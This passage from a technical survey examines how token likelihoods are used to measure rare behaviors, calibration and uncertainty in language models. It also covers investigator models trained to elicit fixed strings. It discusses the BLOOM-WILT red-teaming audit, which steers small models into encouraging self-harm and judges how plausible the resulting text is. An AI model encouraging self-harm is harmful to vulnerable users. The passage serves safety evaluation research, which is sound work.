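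### The BLOOM-WILT audit

A recent audit shows this in practice. It builds on BLOOM (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic tool that tests a model for any behavior a researcher can describe. One AI model works out what the behavior involves, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user in conversations with the target model. A judge model then scores each conversation, and the main result is the share that score at least 7 out of 10. BLOOM is meant to measure how often a behavior occurs, and it lets the target model answer without steering. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody generally knows a behavior's true prevalence, so the absolute figures can't be checked against it.

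In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) adapted the tool to find examples of behaviors that ordinary sampling rarely turns up. Their version lets the auditing model revise its messages based on earlier scores and steers the target model's sampling toward the behavior. The unsteered model then scores the text to check that it could plausibly have written that text itself. They tested four small open-weight models on eight behaviors, with 100 three-turn conversations for each pairing of model and behavior.

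Their main example is Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm. "Behavior presence" in the table is the judge's average score as a percentage, so 51% means an average of 5.1 out of 10, not that 51% of replies showed the behavior. The other columns give the probabilities that the unsteered model assigned to the tokens of the replies.

| Replies | Behavior presence | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
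|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one attempt | 23.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% | 0.000001% |
| Baseline, best of 8 attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% | 0.000018% |
| Steered | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% | 0.013% |
| Steered, with revised messages | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% | 0.012% |

Skapars and Manino conclude that their method finds far more of the behavior without making the text less probable. They write that the aim of such an audit is to find examples "that the model itself rates as probable". The steered replies are meant to pass for on-policy text, which is text that comes from the model's own unmodified distribution.

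This holds up well as a statement about wording. The steered replies also fit the model they came from better than they fit other models. When Skapars and Manino scored steered replies from Qwen3.5-4B with the other three models, the geometric mean fell from about 42% to between 12% and 19%. Skapars and Manino added the geometric mean and the minimum because a model can get stuck repeating one statement, which may be improbable the first time but becomes more probable with each repetition. This would raise a plain average, just as padding raises the score of L.

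The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the experiment was mostly designed to produce an average token probability at the baseline level. For each method that made several attempts, Skapars and Manino kept one conversation per scenario, using a rule that held the average token probability at or above the baseline's where possible and otherwise favored the highest behavior score. They also tuned the steering strength to keep the probabilities close to the baseline's.

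The steered averages are above the baseline partly because the steering also concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. When Skapars and Manino offset this effect, the arithmetic mean dropped to 51.6% and the geometric mean to 31.7%, compared with 51.4% and 27.8% for plain sampling in the same test. Behavior presence remained at 97.6%. So the steering can produce the behavior in text with close to ordinary predictability, which is arguably a better result for their purposes than the higher averages in the main table.

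Those higher averages are a sign of unusual text. The standard error Skapars and Manino give for the single-attempt baseline implies that the geometric mean had a standard deviation of about 3 points across conversations. The steered replies with revised messages averaged 13 points higher, roughly four standard deviations above what the model normally writes.

### What the averages leave open

None of this establishes how often the behavior occurs. Skapars and Manino capped replies at 250 tokens. In a reply of that length, a behavior rate of one in a million lowers the mean by 0.055 per token relative to a behavior that always occurs. The steered replies' geometric mean is higher than the single-attempt baseline's by about 0.40 per token, seven times that amount. The steered replies could therefore show a one-in-a-million behavior and still score well above the baseline because their wording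 is more predictable.

If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 40%, the total probability of an exact 250-token reply is about 1 in 10⁹⁹. At 26.8%, it is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. Both totals are lower bounds on how often the model shows the behavior in the reply, but they are too low to be useful.

The arithmetic mean, the main probability score in the audit, is even less sensitive. In one conversation that Skapars and Manino print, a user describes feeling "non-existent" after a breakup. The baseline reply suggests seeing a mental health professional and has an arithmetic mean of 53%. A steered reply that got the judge's highest score for encouraging self-harm has 48%. The scores differ by only five points, and we can't tell from that difference how often the model would give either reply.

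Skapars and Manino also set a floor on single-token probabilities. The steering can't choose a token that has a probability below 1 in 10,000 under the unsteered model, unless every token falls below that. Ordinary sampling doesn't always meet this standard, since the baseline replies contained tokens with probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million. The floor rules out text that depends on one extremely unlikely token, but it doesn't usefully limit how rare the behavior can be. Two decision tokens at the floor are enough for a rate of 1 in 100 million, and a reply that turns to the behavior gradually would never reach the floor. Removing the floor cut the smallest token probability from 0.013% to 0.00087% but moved the arithmetic mean by only half a point, so the average barely reflects the least likely tokens.

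Averaging can also hide improbability in conversations with several turns. The unsteered model scores each reply given the conversation so far, including earlier steered replies. Once a model has encouraged self-harm in the first turn, doing so again in the second may be quite predictable. The average over a three-turn conversation then gives little weight to the first turn, even if the unsteered model would hardly ever have encouraged self-harm there.

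### What repeated sampling adds

The best evidence on frequency in the audit comes from a separate experiment. For six combinations of model and behavior, Skapars and Manino sampled the target model's ordinary, unsteered replies to single messages. They counted how many replies per message they had to draw before the best ordinary replies scored as high, on average, as one steered reply. The count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5, and was highest for Qwen3.5-4B's encouragement of self-harm.

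This supports their approach. In all six cases, ordinary sampling eventually found replies that the judge scored as highly, so the model can show this behavior without steering. A type of reply that comes up once in 300 draws has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 898. The counts can't be converted directly into behavior rates, because they combine 100 different messages and the hardest of these can require most of the draws. But unlike the average token probabilities, they come from observing what the unsteered model does.

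In the same experiment, the other scores predicted frequency poorly. Political bias and self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B had similar gaps between steered and unsteered behavior scores (48 and 44 points) but needed 63 and 898 draws. Political bias had almost the same unsteered score in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B (28% and 27%) but needed 63 and 491 draws. Skapars and Manino say that their scores do not correspond neatly to how often the unsteered model produces a behavior. They also found that the high-scoring ordinary replies were not the ones steering had produced, so the steered examples may not represent how the behavior usually occurs.

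This matters when people use such an audit to compare models. For encouraging self-harm, Llama-3.2-3B scored 83% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 51% under the best-of-8 baseline. With steering and revised messages, both scored about 100%, and Skapars and Manino describe them as equally unsafe. That may be right if "unsafe" means that a model can be made to encourage self-harm in plausible-sounding text. But the 32-point difference under ordinary sampling suggests that users wouldn't encounter this behavior equally often in the two models.

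Skapars and Manino argue that a specific example is more useful to developers than an estimated probability, because a developer can read the example to work out what went wrong, then use it to train the behavior away or to improve a monitor meant to catch it. A deployed model has so many conversations that even very rare failures will reach someone. For those uses, a steered reply in the model's own style is valuable whether the behavior occurs once in a thousand replies or once in a million. Developers do need the rate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or which of two failures to fix first. Steered samples can help estimate it if researchers correct for the steering. Angell and colleagues estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples this way.

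## Whether sequence scores are calibrated

Researchers often use a reply's total or mean per-token likelihood score as a measure of the model's confidence, assuming that more probable replies are more likely to be correct. This assumption holds fairly well for single-token answers but much less well for whole replies, and some of the evidence for it comes from tests that happen to reward short answers.

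### Calibration of single tokens

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes 1,000 predictions, each with a probability of around 0.99. If the model is calibrated, about 990 of them should be correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps. With N predictions in all and n_b of them in bin b,

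ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, but only 48 (80%) are correct. In the other 40 it averages 60%, and 26 (65%) are correct. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option when answering multiple-choice questions. Their confidence then hardly varies between questions, so it also can't show which answers to distrust.

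### From tokens to whole replies

Even if a model's token probabilities were perfect, the total probability of a reply would not be a good estimate of how likely it is to be correct, because the probability of a correct answer is split among its many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it writes these with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and answers "Lyon" the rest of the time. It is right 90% of the time, but no single reply has a probability above 0.4.

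Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.816 to tokens that turn out to be right 80% of the time. Each probability is only 1.6 points too high, or 2% in relative terms, but over 500 tokens the product is too large by a factor of about 20,000. The mean log-likelihood is off by only 0.02, but as in the previous section, the behavior itself may move the mean by about as much. Errors in random directions partly cancel out. If they were independent and typically about 2% per token, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

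An error in one token's probability can change which reply ranks first. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct translation is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, but the correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. It then accurately gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". The wrong translation, "It's ok", therefore ranks first with a score of 0.364, against 0.36 for "That's awesome". With the correct probabilities for the first token, "It's ok" would have scored 0.273 and "That's awesome" 0.42.

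### Recalibrating translation models

Kumar and Sarawagi measured the token calibration of six translation models. They gave each model the correct translation so far and checked its prediction of the next token, so the model's own earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. Their version of ECE, which covers the whole vocabulary rather than just the top choice, ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 points, and five of the six models were overconfident. When the English-to-Vietnamese model was about 98% confident, it was right 82% of the time.

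The end marker was especially badly calibrated. When one English-to-German model predicted it with 90% to 95% confidence, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. This fits the explanation that translations are too short because models overestimate the end marker, but the one Transformer in the study underestimated it. The Transformers that Stahlberg and Byrne tested still gave the empty translation the highest score for many sentences, so we probably can't infer much about the tiny probability of stopping at the beginning of a sentence from calibration at its end.

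The standard correction is temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them to sum to 1. Kumar and Sarawagi instead varied the adjustment from token to token, based on the token's original probability, how widely the model spread its attention over the source sentence, and how much of that sentence it had covered. They also reduced the end marker's probability when coverage was low. They fitted these adjustments on held-out examples without retraining the models.

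For the Vietnamese model, this cut the ECE from 9.8 to 3.5 points and raised BLEU from 26.2 to 26.6. A single temperature cut the ECE almost as much, to 3.8, but lowered BLEU to 26.0. The adjustments also made wider beams less harmful in most of the models. Widening the Transformer's beam from 4 to 12 lowered BLEU by 1.2 before recalibration and by 0.4 after it.

They assessed calibration using BLEU rather than the total likelihood score, which they describe as usually tiny and hard to interpret. They sampled 100 translations from the model, treated them as human references, and calculated the BLEU of the model's chosen translation against them. If the model is calibrated, this expected BLEU should match its actual BLEU. For the Vietnamese model, the gap between the two shrank from 7.3 points to 0.9. The method failed on the Transformer, whose 100 samples were almost identical.

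### Training likelihood to follow quality

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, changed the model's training instead. Most training sets pair each input with a single reference text. A model trained on them learns to make that text probable, but gets no direct practice in ranking the other texts it might write. The researchers added a stage of training to provide this:

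1. Take a model already fine-tuned for a task such as summarization, and have it write several candidates for each training input.
2. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference, using the model's own internal representations of the two texts.
3. For pairs of candidates, train the model to give the better one a higher log-likelihood than the worse one by at least a set margin.
4. Add a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

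For a better candidate y₊, a worse one y₋ and a margin β, the loss in step 3 is

max(0, β − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x))

The experiments measured quality on four summarization datasets with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Before the extra training, removing length normalization from beam search lowered the average score by about 5%. After the training, the models beat the original normalized result by 3.3% without normalization and 3.4% with it. Their quality also kept rising as the search considered more candidates, instead of peaking and then falling.

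Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in a weaker sense than Kumar and Sarawagi do. Their loss depends only on which candidate is better, not on whether probabilities match frequencies. They therefore show that training can make total likelihood a good guide to quality, but not that a summary with a probability of 0.01 has any particular chance of being good. The training also changes what the model writes, so the new totals describe a different model from the original.

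### Grouping replies by meaning

Most work on uncertainty in language models looks for a score that flags wrong answers without changing the model. The simplest scores are the negative total log-likelihood of a reply and the negative mean per token. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, a 2020 paper by Malinin and Gales popularized dividing by length in this field. Researchers also sample several replies and average either score over them, which measures uncertainty about the question rather than about one reply.

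These scores still treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes, instead adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing. Researchers sample several replies and use a second model to check whether each pair of replies imply one another. They put those that do in the same group, add the probabilities within each group, and compute

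semantic entropy = −Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x)

where c runs over the groups. In the example about France, the entropy over the four texts is 1.28, which suggests considerable uncertainty. Over the two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33.

Many versions of semantic entropy replace the total with the mean before adding. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this so that long replies don't contribute disproportionately to the entropy. But geometric means aren't probabilities, so a meaning's share depends on how many tokens the model uses to express it. Suppose the three "Paris" replies have 2, 4 and 7 tokens, counting the end marker. If the model says "Lyon" in 2 tokens, that meaning gets 13% of the sum of the geometric means. If it uses a 7-token sentence instead, the same meaning gets 25%, although its probability is 10%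 in both cases. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids this by keeping the total and rescaling the sampled replies' probabilities to sum to 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence without using token probabilities. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics, trivia and other factual questions, base models, trained only to predict text, were usually well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, supervised fine-tuning on example answers left calibration fairly good, but training on preferences between answers damaged it.

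Calibration was also worse in mathematics when models reasoned before answering. Base models became underconfident, since their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to predict text will be calibrated on meanings if it can predict, before its first token, how its answers will divide among those meanings. It can't predict this for a hard problem until it has worked through the reasoning.

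### Comparing questions and comparing replies

How well the total predicts correctness also depends on whether the replies being compared answer different questions or the same one. Zenn and Geiping found that across the questions in a dataset, higher totals often went with correct answers, most strongly in mathematics. When they compared 32 replies to the same question, the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and it averaged about zero on every dataset except the mathematics one.

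A likely reason is that the total partly reflects how hard the question is. Answers to easy questions tend to be both probable and correct, so the total correlates with correctness across questions, but this correlation doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. When Zenn and Geiping combined several answers by voting, weighting the votes by probability mostly did worse than counting them equally.

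### How length enters the scores

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing a score by length makes it independent of length. They used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on eight translation datasets, rescaled length and each uncertainty score, and fitted a straight line to the score against length. For the negative total, the slope ranged from 0.20 to 0.63, so longer translations looked more uncertain. For the negative mean, it ranged from −0.18 to just below zero, so longer translations looked slightly less uncertain, as one would expect if tokens become easier to predict as a text goes on.

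To correct the scores, they subtract the fitted line, and the remainder shows whether a reply is more or less uncertain than usual for its length. Where quality does vary with length, as in arithmetic problems, they fit a second line to quality and add that trend back. They measured how much average quality rises when the most uncertain outputs are discarded, on a scale where random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. For Llama 3.1 8B translating from Finnish, the correction raised the result for the total from 0.19 to 0.47 but left the result for the mean at 0.52. For Czech, it raised the total's result from 0.42 to 0.47 and the mean's from 0.42 to 0.52.

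For translation, the method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues say that it mostly doesn't, but more than half of the 72 trends in quality with length that they report are statistically significant, although the slopes are small. The automatic quality ratings may also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) finds such a bias in a related kind of metric that scores translations without a reference, and traces it to the metric's training data.

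### When the judge has the same bias

To test an uncertainty score, researchers need to know which answers are correct, and they usually let an automatic judge decide. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the judge and the score are both biased by length, the score can appear to detect mistakes that aren't there. One common judge is a form of ROUGE that balances the share of the reference that appears in the answer against the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words aren't in the reference. Several studies have counted answers below 0.5 as wrong. The total likelihood also ranks the longer answer lower, so it appears to have detected a mistake.

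Random mistakes by the judge do less damage than mistakes that correlate with a score. Santilli and colleagues prove that random mistakes pull every score's AUROC toward 0.5 but are not expected to change the ranking of the scores, as long as the judge is right often enough. Mistakes that correlate with a score raise or lower that score's AUROC. For example, if half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are correct, length doesn't predict correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, ranking short answers above long ones gets an AUROC of 0.63.

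Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of judging answers, on four question-answering datasets and four models. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores when answers were judged by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged them. The language models' judgments also agreed best with those of people, who rated 450 answers. The researchers recommend using language models as judges, but warn that a judge could make the same mistakes as an uncertainty score that uses the same model.

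Length can still predict correctness when grading isn't biased by length, though. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) graded competition mathematics by exact match with the right answer, so a wordy solution couldn't lose marks for its length. Length still predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.965, because models write more on harder problems. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" also seemed to predict correctness, with an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474 once the researchers removed the effect of length.

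Other recent results suggest that much of the signal in some scores comes from length. In *U-Space* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning had an AUROC of 68.6%, almost the same as an estimator trained for the purpose (68.8%). Controlling for length lowered the AUROC to 52.4%. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tested whether scores can separate questions with flawed images from clean ones. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length reached 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.77, so grouping answers by meaning doesn't guarantee a better signal than answer length.

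Dividing by length can also throw away useful information. For systems of several cooperating models, *UMAS* (2026) found that its uncertainty score was less accurate when built from per-token log-probabilities instead of totals. For answers about images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that length normalization hardly changed AUROC on short answers, but raised ECE from 0.038 to 0.062 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.042 to 0.019 on another.

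A more direct check is to compare correct and incorrect answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for answers based on retrieved documents, and length alone then scored between 0.50 and 0.53. The check requires enough variation in length. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), over 99% of one model's replies reached the 256-token limit, so the researchers couldn't make the comparison.

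### Correctness and frequency

These studies all measure how well a score predicts whether an answer is right. Someone investigating a behavior instead wants to know how often the model produces it. Suppose a model names Lyon as the capital of France in 99 of every 100 replies. A score of 99% is far too high as a measure of confidence in the answer, but it accurately estimates how often the model makes this false claim. Recalibrating the score against the correct answer would make it a worse estimate of that frequency.

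The total score needs no calibration against the outside world to measure how often a model produces an exact text, whether that text is true or false. Subtracting a fitted trend from the total may help to find wrong answers, but the result no longer measures that frequency. A high AUROC doesn't show that a score measures it either, because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks replies and would stay the same if we squared every probability.

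Nakkiran and colleagues' count of sampled meanings is the closest of this section's methods to measuring a behavior rate. The share of replies that say "Lyon" estimates the probability that the model says it in any wording, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Like any count, though, it usually misses rare behaviors. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 replies, 50 samples have only a 0.5% chance of including it.

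## Rewards for eliciting a fixed string

Counting sampled replies usually misses rare behaviors, but an investigator model can still learn from the likelihood of a string chosen in advance, as in the method of Li and colleagues. Because they score competing prompts on the same string, dividing the score by the string's length can't change which prompt scores highest. It can change how much the investigator learns from long strings compared with short ones, and how strongly training favors a higher score over varied, natural prompts.

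### How the investigator learns

The investigator reads a target string y and writes a prompt x, and its reward is log p(y | x). The training has four stages:

1. The researchers let the target model continue a million passages of web text greedily, and train the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. Continuing a passage is easy and guessing what came before is hard, so this produces training data for the hard direction cheaply.
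2. For each of 25,000 new strings, the investigator writes five candidate prompts, and the researchers form pairs of them. The prompt with the higher log p(y | x) wins. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.
3. The researchers return to the investigator from stage 1 and repeat stage 2 with a different score, log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y). Here q(x | y) is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write x, and λ is 0.5. A prompt loses points if earlier investigators would often write it.
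4. After four rounds, the researchers mix the four investigators in equal shares.

They added the penalty because the first round tended to produce investigators that just repeated the string in the prompt. Stages 3 and 4 follow the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method that builds its answer as an average of simpler ones.

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 4,096 web passages of 64 tokens each, had Llama-3.1 8B continue them greedily, and used the continuations as target strings. Every string therefore had a suitable prompt, but the investigator never saw it.

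| Investigator | Average elicitation score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (no penalty) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of the four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Entropy measures how varied the prompts are. Round 1 raised the average score but more than halved the entropy. The penalty then pushed round 2 toward new prompts that worked less well, and rounds 3 and 4 recovered most of the loss. The mixture's average score is the average of its four members' scores, so it can't exceed the best member's score. The mixture's advantage appears when researchers draw several prompts for a string and keep the best one.

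One target string gives the weight and habitat of the red panda. In round 1, the investigator wrote a passage with the same facts in almost the same words. In round 2, it wrote a list of common names and measurements, and in round 3, a news report about red panda genetics that breaks off mid-measurement, just where the string begins. All three raise the likelihood of the string, but the first reveals little about the target model except that it copies.

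### Totals or means?

Li and colleagues define the reward as a total but don't say whether they ever divided by length, and no public code appears to settle the question. Judging by the scores, the table seems to report per-token means.

The two target strings of this kind printed in the paper are several dozen tokens long. If −1.229 were a total, the stage 1 investigator would typically find prompts that made the target model write such a passage word for word 29% of the time. That is hard to believe, because the paper reports that this investigator fails to find prompts with high scores. If −1.229 is a per-token mean, the geometric mean token probability is 29%, which is unremarkable for web text. The entropies also suggest per-token averaging. A total entropy of 0.4 would mean that the round 1 investigator effectively chose between one and two prompts for each string, although its prompts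 can be up to 128 tokens long.

The paper doesn't give the length of the target strings, so this example assumes 64 tokens. If the scores are per-token means, the mixture's best prompts give a total log-likelihood of 64 × −0.528 = −33.8, and the target model would write the exact string about once in 500 trillion samples. These prompts are still much better than the ones from stage 1, whose best total would be −54.

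The table could also report means while the training used totals. For the first round, it makes no difference.

### Why the total and the mean rank prompts identically

Let y be a string of T tokens, and let x₁ and x₂ be any two prompts. Then

mean(x₁) − mean(x₂) = (total(x₁) − total(x₂)) ÷ T

T is positive and the same for both prompts, so the two differences have the same sign. The prompt with the higher total therefore also has the higher mean, and prompts with equal totals have equal means. This holds for every pair, so the two scores rank all possible prompts identically.

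The proof requires the string to split into the same tokens after every prompt. This can fail if a prompt ends mid-word and the tokenizer merges the two halves. Researchers can prevent this by tokenizing the string separately. They must also count the end marker either for every prompt or for none.

The same argument applies to the probability of the exact string, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, perplexity and bits per byte, because for a fixed string each of these either always rises or always falls as the total rises. It doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities or to their minimum, which can favor a different prompt from the total.

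In the first round of preference training, Li and colleagues use the reward only to determine which of two prompts scored higher. Given the same candidates, the total and the mean therefore produce the same training pairs and the same investigator. This holds even if the dataset mixes short and long strings, because each comparison is between two prompts for the same string. When they later sample 25 prompts and keep the best, they also keep the same one under either score.

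### How much each string counts

Many reinforcement learning methods use the size of the reward as well as the ranking. They sample a group of prompts for a string, subtract the group's average reward from each prompt's reward, and change each prompt's probability in proportion to this difference, called the advantage. Using the per-token mean as the reward instead of the total divides every advantage by T, the number of tokens in the string.

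Suppose a prompt raises the log-probability of each token by 0.1 compared with the group's average. If the reward is the total log-probability, the prompt's advantage is 0.5 on a 5-token string and 50 on a 500-token string. If the reward is the mean per token, the advantage is 0.1 on both. The total gives every token in the dataset the same weight, so long strings dominate training, while the mean gives every string the same weight. If all the strings have the same length, the mean only shrinks every update by a constant factor, which common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel.

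Some methods also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. Dividing the rewards by the string length T divides both the advantages and the standard deviation by T, so T cancels, and the total and the mean give the same training signal for a string of any length. For example, three prompts with totals of −40, −50 and −60 get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. On a 64-token string, their means are −0.625, −0.781 and −0.938, which give the same advantages.

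The drawback is that the investigator now gets the same signal from a large improvement as from a trivial one. Totals of −49.9, −50 and −50.1 also give 1.22, 0 and −1.22. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for rewards of 0 or 1. Rewards on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight.

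*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies this effect. If the model succeeds with probability p, an improvement gets a weight of 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Without the division, the weight is 1 at every p. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats the extra weight as a flaw, on the grounds that questions with success rates near 50% carry the most information. The extra weight may be useful in elicitation, where the strings of interest are often rare. A log-probability reward gives rare strings even more weight. The slope of log p is 1/p, so an improvement at p = 0.01 counts 50 times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.5.

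### The balance with fluency and diversity

An investigator that only maximized log p(y | x) could settle on one strange prompt per string. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from ordinary text. If q(x) is the probability that the investigator writes x, and p(x) is the probability that the target model would write x as ordinary text, the investigator maximizes

average reward − b × KL(q ‖ p)

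The KL divergence measures how far q is from p, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages prompts that are both varied and fluent.

The best possible investigator has a known form, which Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, use as their starting point. Define q\*(x) = p(x) × exp(reward(x) ÷ b) ÷ Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

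b × log Z − b × KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the investigator. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the optimum. Putting in the two rewards gives

- Total: q\*(x) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^(1/b)
- Mean: q\*(x) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^(1/(bT))

With the total and b = 1, this is Bayes' rule, as Li and colleagues point out. The investigator writes each prompt with the probability that it would have come before the string if the target model had written both. With the mean, b = 1 and T = 64, the exponent is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the string hardly affects which prompts the investigator writes.

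For example, suppose prompt A is 1,000 times as likely as prompt B to occur in ordinary text, but the string's total log-likelihood is 20 higher after B than after A, or 0.31 higher per token. The table shows how often the optimal investigator would write each prompt.

| Penalty strength b | Under the total | Under the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, by 485,000 to 1 | A, by 730 to 1 |
| 0.1 | B, by 10⁸⁴ to 1 | A, by 44 to 1 |
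| 1/64 | B, by more than 10⁵⁰⁰ to 1 | B, by 485,000 to 1 |

So although both scores rank B above A, they can lead to investigators that behave in opposite ways. A researcher can correct for this by dividing b by T if all the strings have the same length, but no single b works for a dataset with mixed lengths. With the mean and b = 0.1, the exponent is 2 for a 5-token string and 0.02 for a 500-token one, so the investigator would optimize strongly for short strings and very little for long ones.

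Li and colleagues weight diversity at 0.6 and fluency at 0.1, so the same derivation gives an optimum proportional to p(x)^(1/6) × p(y | x)^(1/0.6). The string's log-likelihood counts ten times as much as the prompt's. If they had averaged it over 64 tokens and left the other terms as totals, it would have counted 0.16 times as much as the prompt's.

Li and colleagues' training fits this formula only loosely. The theory behind DPO assumes that a prompt with a higher reward wins more often, with a probability that depends on the reward gap. They always make the higher-scoring prompt the winner, so the investigator's training in round 1 doesn't reflect the size of the gap.

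From round 2 on, the choice between totals and means can change which prompt wins, because the score has two parts. Suppose prompt C gives a 64-token string a mean log-probability of −0.6 per token, and C itself has a total log-probability of −20 under the earlier investigators. For prompt D, these figures are −1.0 and −50. Using totals, C scores −38.4 + 10 = −28.4 and D scores −64 + 25 = −39, so C wins. Using the mean for the string only, C scores 9.4 and D scores 24, so D wins, almost entirely because the earlier investigators were unlikely to produce it. If both parts are means and the prompts also have 64 tokens, every term shrinks by the same factor and C wins again. The entropies in the first table look like means per token, so the penalty may be a mean too, but the paper doesn't specify this.

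Dividing advantages by their standard deviation removes the problem only if the penalty stays outside the reward, as in GRPO. Researchers who subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing still have to choose b based on the aggregation.

### Four likelihood rewards compared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the closest experimental test, rewarding reasoning that made a reference answer more likely. The reference answer stays fixed while the reasoning varies, just as a target string stays fixed while the prompts vary.

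They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, using four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have mostly long answers and about 50,000 examples each. They tested the total, the mean, the plain probability and the arithmetic mean, along with ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples an answer and checks it.

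The first table shows the percentage of short answers that were correct when the trained model chose the most probable token at each step.

| Model and dataset | Checked answers | Total | Mean | Probability | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
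| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 39.2 |

The total and the mean never differ by more than 0.8 points, and each is ahead twice. The two log-likelihood rewards did worse when the researchers sampled the answers instead. For Llama on MATH, accuracy fell to about 35% with either, compared with 41% for the plain probability. But both rewards gave much better perplexity on the reference answers (2.2 with the total, 7.1 with the plain probability). A log-probability drops sharply as the probability approaches zero, so the models learned to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

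For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the mean log-likelihood of the reference answer. The last column gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, without reasoning.

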